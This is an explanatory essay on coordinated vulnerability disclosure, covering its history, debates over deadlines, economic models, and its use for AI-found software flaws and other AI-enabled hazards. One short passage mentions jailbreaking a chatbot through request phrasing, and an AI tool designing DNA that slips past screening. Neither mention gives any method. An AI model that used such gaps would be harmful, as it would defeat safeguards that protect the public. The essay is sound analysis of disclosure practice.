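# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for warning about AI-enabled hazards

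## What coordinated vulnerability disclosure is and how it arose

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual procedure in computer security for handling a newly discovered flaw in software or hardware. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the company or group that can repair it. The two sides try to agree on timing, and the details become public later, normally once a repair exists. Researchers and software companies fought over this procedure for some twenty years, and they still disagree about how long to wait before publishing. The question of whom to tell first now extends beyond ordinary computer security, because developers of artificial intelligence (AI) come across dangers in their own work, including software flaws that their models find.

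Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. One kind of vulnerability is a buffer overflow. For example, an email program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for the sender's name and copy in whatever name arrives without checking its length. A 500-byte name spills into the neighbouring memory, and if an attacker chooses the extra bytes well, the computer will run them as instructions.

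The missing length check is the vulnerability. An exploit is software that uses the vulnerability, here perhaps a short script that creates the malicious message. A patch is an update that fixes the vulnerability, in this case by rejecting names that are too long. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in a public catalogue that gives the flaw a number, so that an administrator who sees it in both a news story and the maker's notice can tell that they concern the same bug.

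The finder is whoever discovers the flaw, such as a hobbyist, a security firm or, more recently, an AI system. The owner made or maintains the flawed product and can change it. Most security texts say "vendor", but the software trade group BSA uses "owner", which also fits a volunteer who maintains free software. A coordinator is a third party that takes in reports, checks them and passes them to those who can act. Users, including administrators who run systems for other people, install the patch. The public learns of the flaw near the end of the process, and until then some people are exposed to a risk they don't know about.

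### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that the email program crashes when she feeds it oversized names. She then confirms that the crash has security consequences by checking which versions have the flaw and whether the overflow can run code. Next she sends the owner a private report with enough detail for the owner's programmers to reproduce the crash.

The owner acknowledges the report and confirms the vulnerability again independently. This check matters because finders can overestimate or underestimate severity, and Householder and colleagues warn that an adversary may send reports to probe or distract an organisation. The two sides are by now in the private period, which runs from the first confidential warning to the publication of details. Security texts call this period an embargo.

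A fix that takes an afternoon to write can take much longer to test. Katie Moussouris pointed out in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that if an update failed in even 1% of tests, the failure could affect millions of customers. The owner has to test the patch with all the other products its customers run, which an outsider can hardly do. The finder can help by checking whether the patch fully fixes the vulnerability.

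When the patch is ready, the owner releases it with an advisory, a public notice that lists the product, the vulnerable versions, the severity of the flaw and what users should do. The advisory usually includes the CVE number. The details of the flaw are published last, including how it works, where it is in the code and sometimes demonstration code. Defenders use these details to test whether the patch works and to look for similar mistakes elsewhere, but attackers can use them against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The interval between the patch's release and its installation, called the patch gap, can be long.

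Many cases involve only a finder and an owner. A coordinator comes in when the finder cannot reach the owner, when the two disagree, or when one flaw affects many owners. Staff at CERT/CC first decide whether to take a case, then contact the owner and start planning publication, typically for 45 days after the first contact attempt. If the owner does not reply, the staff try to alert companies that build the flawed component into their own products, send the owner a reminder, and publish.

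Real cases do not always follow this order. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the procedure to two questions that everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". Neither question is specific to software, which is one reason to think the procedure might also work for other kinds of hazards.

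### Silence and full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told only the vendor, according to the security technologist Schneier (2001) in *Crypto-Gram*. From 1988, CERT/CC acted as a clearinghouse that verified reports, alerted vendors, and published flaws once a fix was available. Schneier thought waiting for a fix ruined the arrangement, because a vendor could avoid publication by never producing one. Some vendors threatened researchers or ran smear campaigns against them, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

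In *Pro Disclosure*, a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Corey (1994) agreed with another subscriber's complaint that the advisories CERT/CC did publish told people which vendors had patches and little else. An administrator whose system descended from the same code as the patched systems, but came from an unlisted vendor, had no way to tell whether it was at risk.

Bugtraq was the main home of the rival norm, full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw to everyone at once. An earlier semi-private list, Zardoz, had circulated such material among selected subscribers from 1989 to 1991, but Bugtraq, which began in 1993, was open to anybody. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999) makes the case for full disclosure at length and gives two reasons why quiet reporting fails. First, the honest finder is often not the first to know, because attackers may have held an exploit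 for months or years. Second, exploits tend to surface while the vendor is still working on the patch, sometimes because of a leak and sometimes because of rediscovery, when a second person finds the same flaw. The argument rests mostly on rediscovery, because if it is common, secrecy protects users less than it seems to.

Rauch also claimed that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overflows, so that new exploits of this type had fallen from ten a week to a trickle. He gave no source for the count, and he had helped to found the company that ran Bugtraq. In 2010 buffer overflows were still common enough for Microsoft to use them as its example of a simple flaw.

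The two camps were closer in practice than in rhetoric. Rauch noted that Bugtraq always encouraged people to notify the vendor before posting, and that many did. Publishing also benefited the finders. Goerzen and Coleman describe in *Wearing Many Hats* how hackers of the 1990s used it, along with a good deal of public relations, to turn themselves from suspects into employable security experts.

The dispute reached its height in 2001, when Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called full disclosure "information anarchy". He listed five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that were written after researchers had demonstrated the flaws involved. Schneier replied by describing a "window of exposure", a curve of the danger from one flaw over time. The curve is close to zero while nobody knows of the flaw, climbs as word spreads, and jumps by orders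 of magnitude once somebody writes an exploit, because unskilled people can then do what previously took an expert. It falls when a patch appears, but never to zero, because many machines remain unpatched. The area under the curve is the total exposure, which both camps wanted to keep small. They disagreed over whether to keep the danger low through secrecy, which might prolong it for years, or to publish and accept a spike in the hope of ending it sooner.

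In these terms, Culp and Schneier disagreed about how soon attackers would have found the flaw anyway and how fast vendors would move without public pressure. These are factual questions, but neither man had measured the answers. Culp relied on five attacks, and Schneier on about eight years of watching vendors respond to embarrassment. It is hard to settle much with that evidence, although Schneier's point about incentives does explain why the older system left flaws open.

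Schneier, though a leading advocate of openness, accepted limits on it. He wanted researchers to warn the vendor a few weeks before publishing and then publish on schedule, and he condemned the distribution of easy-to-use exploits. He opposed any publication of a flaw in a critical system, such as air traffic control, if the flaw was hard to fix and exploiting it would do serious harm.

### The deadline as a compromise

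By then CERT/CC had changed its own rule. In an October 2000 notice to Bugtraq, it announced that it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, barring special circumstances (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits. This disclosure deadline gives the software's owner time to act before publication but no power to prevent it. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the period is still 45 days, but it can be shorter or longer if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established technical standard.

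A fixed disclosure period works best when only one vendor has to prepare a fix. In October 2001 a research group in Oulu, Finland, found flaws in SNMP, a protocol that administrators use to monitor network equipment. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, writes that the group decided against publishing because the problem was so large, and that CERT/CC took over coordinating the repair. CERT/CC attributed the late publication to the large number of vendors that had to prepare a fix.

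Some people rejected the compromise. In 2002 a new mailing list, Full Disclosure, offered an alternative to Bugtraq, whose moderation annoyed some members. Subscribers to the new list often posted working exploit code in its early days. Most vendors, meanwhile, had come to call private reporting "responsible disclosure", a term that implied other kinds of disclosure were irresponsible.

On 20 July 2010, Google's security team criticized the term "responsible disclosure" in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010). They complained that vendors were invoking responsibility to put off repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws with the same tools. Leaving a flaw open that long, they argued, could itself be irresponsible. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software.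 In a note added that September, they denied that the limit was meant to punish slow vendors. They estimated that after 60 days users are better off knowing about a flaw, because they can then switch off the service or restrict access to it even without a patch.

Microsoft dropped the old name two days later. Moussouris credited the phrase "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation, and mentioned that the title of a draft international standard no longer included the word "responsible". In Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Matt Thomlinson conceded that the new approach was not very different from the old one. The finder reports to the owner, directly or through a coordinator, and withholds details until the owner has had a chance to offer a tested remedy. The only real addition was that details may come out earlier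 if attacks are under way, with the finder and owner giving users the same advice.

Both companies now agreed that the finder should warn the owner privately first and publish later, but they disagreed about who should set the publication date. Microsoft left the date to negotiation, and Google complained that this let a slow owner keep asking for more time. Google let the finder set the date, so the flaw could be made public before a difficult repair was finished.

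Google's approach spread further after 2014, when it started Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. The team gives each product's owner 90 days to fix a flaw. When it began, according to its manager Tim Willis, some flaws took more than six months to fix; by 2019 owners were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within the deadline. The team had made only two exceptions in five years, which must have helped convince owners that it would enforce the deadline. The 97.7% figure comes from Project Zero and covers only its own reports. There is no comparison group, and owners may have sped up for other reasons.

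The later changes concern the patch gap. Project Zero had been free to publish details as soon as a patch came out, which left users little time to install it. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days in every case, hoping that owners who wanted more time for installation would patch sooner. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly they patched. The team then adopted a policy it called "90+30". If the owner releases a patch within 90 days, the team publishes details 30 days after the patch, so a fix on day 40 leads to publication on day 70. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90. An owner that is nearly finished can ask for 14 extra days, but any it uses are deducted from the users' 30, so a patch on day 100 leads to publication on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the owner has 7 days to release a patch instead of 90.

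The international standard for vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, covers the order of events but leaves the number of days to each organisation's policy. It first appeared in 2014, with a second edition as ISO (2018), and sets out how vendors should receive reports and publish remedies. A vendor that follows it must state in its disclosure policy how finders can make contact, but a timeline for disclosure is optional. The introduction states that no single fixed process can cover every case. ISO confirmed the edition in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

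### Breach notices, incident reports and public warnings

People often use "disclosure" for three other kinds of message, and the email program shows how they differ. Suppose thieves use the overflow to break into a law firm and copy its clients' letters. Householder and colleagues would call the break-in an incident, which is a violation or attempted violation of a security policy. An incident need not involve a vulnerability, since a thief may have guessed a password, and a vulnerability can exist for ten years without an incident.

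The law firm now writes to its clients to tell them what the thieves took. This breach notification goes to victims after the harm has occurred, so that they can change passwords or watch their bank accounts. The clients cannot repair the email program, and the program's owner may not know that it has a flaw.

The firm may also have to report the break-in to a regulator. A regulator can investigate, penalize the firm, or notice that several firms have suffered the same attack, but it does not maintain the email program either. If the firm works out how the thieves got in and tells the program's owner, that separate message starts a CVD case.

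A public warning reaches everyone exposed at the same moment, but it is useful only if they can act without the owner's help. CERT/CC issued such a warning in 2004, when it responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by advising people to use a different one. Householder and colleagues recall that the advice was controversial, and they ask readers to imagine modern equivalents such as "drive a different car". CVD also ends with a message to the public, but a private message goes first to someone who can remove the cause. When attacks begin, the case for keeping that message private weakens, and CVD starts to merge with public warning.

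### Four kinds of AI-enabled hazard

Some writers have already applied ideas from CVD to AI. In a 2026 essay for Aspen Digital, four authors from the telecommunications company Comcast argue that developers should not decide alone who gets early access to AI models with strong hacking skills. They want public rules, modeled on vulnerability disclosure, for who qualifies and in what order. Their proposal governs access to a tool that finds flaws, whereas CVD governs information about one flaw at a time. They give no figures to support their claim that CVD sped up security progress, and Comcast, as a large network operator, would be a natural candidate for the early access they describe. A closer test of the CVD model would need to identify, for each hazard, who would receive the private warning and what they could do with it.

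Among AI-enabled hazards, the case most like ordinary vulnerability disclosure is a flaw that an AI system finds in someone else's software. The software has an owner, who can usually write a patch. It is less clear whether maintainers can keep up, because an AI system may produce reports faster than they can read them.

An AI system can also expose a gap in a safeguard. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and an AI design tool might produce a sequence that the screening software fails to recognise. The software's makers can improve it, but many companies may use the same or similar software, and a description of the gap is close to instructions for getting through it.

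Sometimes the flaw is in an AI model itself, as when phrasing a request a certain way gets a chatbot to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The developer is the obvious party to fix it, but may have no equivalent of adding a length check to ordinary software, which closes the hole and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

The hardest case for CVD is a dangerous ability with no owner to warn. A developer might discover that its model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The developer can restrict that model, but it cannot remove the underlying knowledge from the world or stop other developers' models from acquiring the same ability. There is also no vendor that can fix the human body's vulnerability to the pathogen. Hospitals, vaccine makers and public health agencies could reduce the harm, but they do not control its source, so the developer has no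 one to send the first private report that CVD calls for.

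## The argument for warning the owner first

For ordinary software, it seems obvious that the owner should hear of a flaw first, because the owner can repair it and hardly anyone else can. But some premises of the argument may be false for a gap in DNA screening, or for an AI model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, so anyone who wants to warn the owner first in those cases needs to examine the whole argument.

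### The duty to warn

The argument starts from a moral duty to warn people of danger. Suppose a woman walking past a house smells gas. She did not cause the leak and it isn't her job to deal with it, but she ought to tell someone. The people inside are in danger and may not have noticed, and she only has to knock on the door to warn them. A researcher who finds that a long name overruns an email program's memory is in much the same position, because she knows of a danger to the program's users that they cannot see.

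The duty to warn people in danger does not by itself explain why she should start with the owner. With the gas leak, she might well knock on the door first and ring the gas company second. The order changes for software because she cannot tell a million users about the flaw without also telling thieves, and most of those users could not repair the program anyway. The owner can end the danger for all of them, and one private message is enough to start the repair. The first warning should therefore go to whoever can end the danger.

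On this account, the finder owes the warning to the users and tells the owner first because that should leave the users safest. The owner has no independent right to hear first. Evans and colleagues at Google reasoned similarly. They defined responsible conduct as whatever makes end users safer, and wanted both vendors and researchers to meet that standard. If an owner cannot or will not act, the finder no longer has this reason to tell it first, but still owes the users a warning.

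People who accept the duty can still disagree about timing. If the researcher publishes and thieves use her description, she has helped them, whereas if she stays quiet and they find the flaw themselves, she has only failed to stop them. Someone who thinks this difference matters morally will want a longer private period than someone who only adds up the losses.

### Six conditions

Telling the owner first, and keeping the details from everyone else for a while, is a good way to carry out the duty when six things are true:

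1. The hazard has an owner whom the finder can identify.
2. The owner can remove the hazard in a foreseeable time.
3. The information stays out of hostile hands in the meantime.
4. The fix reaches the people exposed to the hazard.
5. The prospect of publication moves the owner to act.
6. The people kept waiting could not have protected themselves much better had they known.

The email program has an identifiable owner, the company that sells it, but a shared standard such as SNMP, the network protocol in which the Oulu group found flaws, has no single owner of this kind. Many firms build their own versions, and each can repair only its own. Lin, Hassan and Adams, software researchers who studied the organisations that assign CVE numbers, examined flaws that affect the products of several such organisations. For one class of these flaws, the median delay between the first patch and the last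 ranged from 35 days to more than a year. The first patch may therefore alert attackers to a flaw that other firms have not yet fixed.

The time a repair takes depends on the kind of mistake. A missing length check is quick to add, even if testing takes weeks, but a design error may mean rebuilding part of the product, so Google's security team wanted deadlines to vary with the complexity of the fix. Some repairs have no date. A pacemaker might accept radio commands from anyone nearby and run software that the maker cannot change after it is implanted. The maker could correct the next model, but patients with the old one would wait for years, and a private period with no natural end would amount to secrecy. Schneier's exception for hard-to-fix flaws in air traffic control covers the same sort of case.

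Secrecy is most likely to hold when a flaw takes rare equipment or months of expert work to find, but it often fails without the finder knowing. Project Zero regularly had what Willis called "bug collisions", in which the team found a flaw and then learned that an attacker had already exploited it. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, give an older example from the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Security professionals withheld information about a weakness in DNS, and attackers knew of it long before most defenders did. Bellovin and Bush think the silence probably delayed the cryptographic protection that DNS needed. How long a finder can count on secrecy depends on how often, and how soon, others find the same flaw.

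If the email program runs on the owner's servers, a fix reaches everyone at once without users doing anything. If it runs on customers' machines, each customer has to install the patch, and some will put it off or never hear of it. Willis argued that finding and fixing a bug does not make users safer until they know about it and, usually, patch their devices. The patch can also increase the danger to those who wait, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. A factory that cannot stop its machines to update them may be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

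The threat of publication works best on a company that could lose customers to a rival. Swire (2001) argued in a draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, that companies with monopoly power will try to hide more about their systems than is good for society. He expected the same of government agencies, which don't compete for customers. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings may care a great deal about her users, but a deadline does not give her more time to fix a flaw.

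The last condition for waiting is that attackers would gain more from the news than users would. Someone who reads email on a phone can do very little about a program that mishandles long names, except stop using email. The administrator of a company's mail server could switch off the service, restrict who can reach it or press the vendor for more information. Google's team had such steps in mind when it set its 60-day limit. CERT/CC's advice in 2004 to change browsers also depended on users having another browser to switch to. The condition may hold for most users but not for a few, who then have a claim to be warned before the rest.

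All six are matters of degree, and strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A repair that takes two years is tolerable if nobody else is likely to find the flaw. A leak on day five does little harm if the patch comes out on day six and installs automatically. A missing owner is harder to make up for, because the finder has nobody to tell, however well she keeps the secret.

### The full-disclosure objection

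Advocates of full disclosure accept the duty to warn but dispute that a private period serves users. They think it mainly serves the vendor, which keeps selling the product and avoids embarrassing publicity while its customers run software it knows is unsafe. Google's team reported in 2010 that it was seeing more and more attacks through flaws the vendor had long known about. Swire's later article *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes an owner's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive, such as protecting a trade secret. An owner can cite security while acting on the competitive motive, and outsiders will struggle to tell which motive it has.

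Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, went further and argued that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security. In his example, the Federal Communications Commission required telephone companies to report large service disruptions and wanted to extend the rule to high-speed data lines and wireless networks. In June 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep the reports secret, fearing that they would show terrorists where to strike. A telephone company with frequent breakdowns would presumably have liked that secrecy too, since its customers could not then compare it with a more reliable competitor.

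Defenders of CVD can accept nearly all of this and still want a private period. The complaint is mostly about indefinite secrecy, which a disclosure deadline prevents. There is also evidence that immediate publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through more limited channels. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack after the report, sped up the spread of attacks and let them reach more of the target population.

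That comparison is not an experiment, and the flaws people post in full may differ from the ones they report quietly. The harm that most worries full-disclosure advocates, theft through a secret flaw that the victim never notices, is also hard to count in any study of recorded attacks. But the result fits Schneier's own account, in which the danger from a flaw jumps once an exploit is public. The reply is weakest for the administrator who would have switched off the mail server. A deadline limits how long she goes without knowing about the flaw, but until then she runs a risk that someone else has decided not to tell her about.

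### When disclosure helps security

Swire returned to the subject in a full article. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say that there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system is safer when outsiders can inspect it and point out its weaknesses. Armies, on the other hand, warn that "loose lips sink ships". Swire thought each could be right in its own setting, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The two quantities give four cases:

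| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publication is clearly right in the open-source case, as secrecy is in the military case. When a fact is already in the public domain, neither attackers nor defenders gain much from hearing it again. Information sharing is the difficult case because the same facts are valuable to both sides, and the sensible course is to give them to defenders while trying to keep them from attackers.

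CVD can be understood as a way to turn a flaw that is best disclosed only to the owner into one that is best published. Before a patch exists, the details would help thieves a great deal, and the owner is the defender who can best use them, so the finder shares them with the owner alone. Once most users have installed the patch, the details are of little use to thieves but can still teach other programmers to avoid the mistake, so publication becomes the better choice. This change never happens for a flaw that nobody can patch, because its details remain useful to thieves.

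Swire's 2001 draft also tried to explain why secrecy fails so often in computing, using the example of a pit that a homeowner has covered with leaves to catch trespassers. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it, or sees a friend fall in, will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. Mass-market software seldom faces a first attack in this sense, because a thief can buy the email program, feed it ten thousand malformed names at home and learn from every crash without the owner noticing. A software company also cannot easily rearrange a product that is already on its customers' computers, whereas the homeowner can dig new pits between attacks.

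*Security by Obscurity*, a comment on the article by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that this depends on how easily attackers can test a system. Secrecy does little where testing is easy, and makes more sense where it is impossible, expensive or pointless. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result using a mathematical game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In the game, a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, which can be the best policy only if the hacker needs few resources to search for unknown flaws. If searching takes many resources, the update may reveal a flaw that the hacker would not otherwise have looked for, and users who don't install it are left unprotected.

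Swire concluded that the case for openness is weaker than the computer experts' slogan suggests. Their position holds only if disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people, and he argued that one or more of these conditions often fails in practice. He compared the belief that attackers already know about a flaw to the efficient-markets hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect the available information. Secrecy suits an organisation that can verify who its defenders are and order them to act, while disclosure does more good when the defenders are numerous strangers whom nobody can reach privately or command. Most software users are such strangers, so even a policy that starts with a private warning has to end with public disclosure.

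Swire announced the article in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, told him to consider not publishing it. Aitel objected to the claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He pointed out that people know whether someone has stolen their chair today, but not whether someone has hacked them. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on defenders learning from attacks. A defender will notice the trespasser who falls into the pit, but may learn nothing from a thief who copies files, even though the thief learns a good deal.

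In reply to another critic, Swire accepted cryptographers' rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, but he wanted to know how far the rule extended beyond ciphers. The rule applies poorly to a flaw in software that is already in use. A cipher designer can plan for disclosure before anyone relies on the cipher, while the owner of the email program learns of the overflow only after millions of people depend on the program.

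### How long the owner should have

Swire's four cases don't settle how long the private period should last. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT/CC that sets this period in the public interest, knowing that the vendor will react. The vendor picks the patch date that costs it least. A faster patch costs more to write, and the vendor bears only part of the losses users suffer while they wait for it. Publication makes attacks more likely. The paper shows that, under these assumptions, the vendor will typically release the patch later than is best for society, and that the public body can correct this by shortening the private period. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure.

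The numbers in this example are invented. Let one unit of cost be the total that users lose each day while the flaw is secret. Suppose that a patch finished on day *t* costs the vendor 1,600/*t* units to write, that the vendor bears a quarter of the users' losses, that publishing the flaw multiplies daily losses by ten until the patch comes out, and that everybody installs the patch immediately. Without a deadline, the vendor's total cost is 1,600/*t* + *t*/4, which is lowest on day 80. Society bears all of the users' losses, so its total cost is 1,600/*t* + *t*, which is lowest on day 40.

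| Deadline | Day of patch | Cost of writing it | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Day 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Day 10 | about 25 | 64 | 160 | 224 |

With a deadline on day 40, the vendor finishes on day 40, because each further day would cost it 2.5 units, a quarter of the tenfold losses, and save it at most one unit in programming costs. A deadline on day 10 more than doubles the total cost compared with having no deadline. Hurrying that much would cost the vendor more than missing the date, so it finishes around day 25, and for fifteen days thieves can read about an unpatched flaw.

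The same reasoning explains why no single number of days suits every flaw. The right deadline depends on how much of the users' losses the vendor bears and how much publication helps attackers, both of which are hard to measure. The vendor must also believe the deadline, because a vendor that expects an extension will go back to the schedule it would have chosen alone.

Arora, Telang and Xu then allow some users to protect themselves before a patch exists, for instance by switching off the service. Publication now does less harm, which gives the public body more leverage and shortens the private period further. But the total cost can rise, because attackers can use the earlier announcement against users who cannot protect themselves. These two groups of users correspond to the mail administrator and the phone user, so a policy designed for the administrator may not be good for the phone user.

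### Does publication speed up repairs?

The main statistical evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched public and non-public flaws. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If the chance of a patch had been a steady 1% a day before disclosure, it would be about 2.5% a day afterwards, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than the rest.

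The effect is large, but it does not come from a randomized experiment. It also reflects actual publication, whereas a disclosure deadline relies on the threat of publication. A vendor that hurries once its customers have read about a flaw might not hurry when publication is two months away. Quicker repairs alone would favour publishing every flaw immediately over CVD. The case for a private period also depends on the claim that attackers would do more damage during the shorter wait for a repair after immediate publication than during the longer wait while the flaw is private.

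A reanalysis shows that the estimated effect of disclosure depends heavily on the statistical method. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a personal blog post, used the researchers' shared data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. The blogger suspected that finders tend to report the most serious flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that private reporting lengthened the wait for a patch by 35% on average, and by 63% in a later version of the model.

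That conclusion seems backwards. The blogger used a Cox model, a standard method for data on waiting times, in which a positive coefficient means that the event tends to happen sooner. The average coefficient for private reports is positive, so unless the groups are mislabeled, private reports got patches somewhat sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors are also positive, and Arora and colleagues likewise found faster patching for both. For a flaw of average severity, the model's estimates are that private reports got patches sooner in 2001 and 2002 but later in 2003. The blogger also acknowledged that the first version of the model fits the data poorly. These problems don't refute the 2010 study, but the blog post doesn't independently support it.

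Evidence about deadlines comes mainly from the organisations that set them. Willis reported in 2020 that vendors fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within 90 days. That figure is now dated, and it describes vendors dealing with a well-staffed team backed by Google's name. A hobbyist who gave the same vendors the same deadline might not have done as well.

The figure also counts a flaw as fixed once the vendor releases a patch, even a poor one. Willis complained that patches too often left the underlying mistake in place, so attackers could revive an old exploit with small changes, and he worried that pressure for speed might encourage such patches. But when Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor choose the quality of its patch as well as the release date, a longer private period did not always produce a better patch.

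## Software flaws found by AI models

CVD should work best for the ordinary bugs that AI models find in other people's software. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates that verify a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, which is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-5194.

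Except that an AI model found the flaw, this case could have happened in 2010. The difficulty is the number of such cases. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of them.

### From candidate to advisory

Each of the 37,966 began as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. A candidate may then go to one of six outside security firms, whose staff try to reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, they judge its severity and write a report, which goes privately to the project's maintainers. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws and publishes its counts on a dashboard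 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged once the maintainers respond to it, and a flaw as patched once they release a fix, even if they never replied. The count of patched flaws does not show how many users have installed the fixes. The last step is an advisory, either a CVE record or a similar notice on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Anthropic lets the maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release the fix without one.

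Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by 2 November, 3,225 (63%) went directly to maintainers without the independent check that outside firms gave the other 1,862. Anthropic warns that the direct reports may contain false positives. In May it said it sent unreviewed reports because some maintainers had asked for them, but in November it described such requests as just one of the circumstances in which it does so. Sending raw findings gives an earlier warning to maintainers who have agreed to check them, but it shifts the firms' work onto those who have not agreed, who may be volunteers.

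The firms also correct the model's severity ratings. They gave the same rating as Claude to 88% of 1,868 findings, but agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings. Maintainers, who know how people use their software, can be stricter still. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on 27 flaws that had CVE records by May. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating. By the model's assessment, a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows, could let an attacker control workflows that should have been out of reach. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. It is hard to tell from source code alone who is likely to hold such a credential.

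### Thousands of reports, hundreds of patches

Anthropic first published its counts in May 2026. Coopersmith (2026) quoted them in a message to a security mailing list, titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and pointed out that "disclosed" in the counts means reported to maintainers, not made public.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
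| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed in review | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The two columns are not quite comparable. Just before the November update, Anthropic found that many of its reports duplicated one another and stopped counting the extra ones, so some totals fell between October and November.

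The 94.2% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is hardly ever reachable. Echo, the security company that compiled the May figures for Help Net Security, suspects that the reviewed candidates were among the best, which would make the rate a poor guide to the rest. By November, about 28,000 candidates had not gone to a firm or directly to a maintainer. The firms would need nearly three years to review those at their average pace since May, about 27 a day, even if the models found nothing more.

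Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, and that share understates how many they will eventually fix. Many of the reports were recent, and each new batch lowers the percentage when it goes out. Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them and it has to search for them itself. Some reports are wrong and will never lead to a patch.

Recent reports can't account for the whole gap, though. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those 1,596 flaws in more than five months. The real figure is presumably lower, since some of the patches must be for flaws reported later. It could be higher only if many of the May reports were duplicates or if Anthropic missed many repairs. Project Zero's rate of 97.7% within 90 days is far higher, but many of the owners it dealt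 with were large companies with paid security staff, and it did not send them thousands of unreviewed findings.

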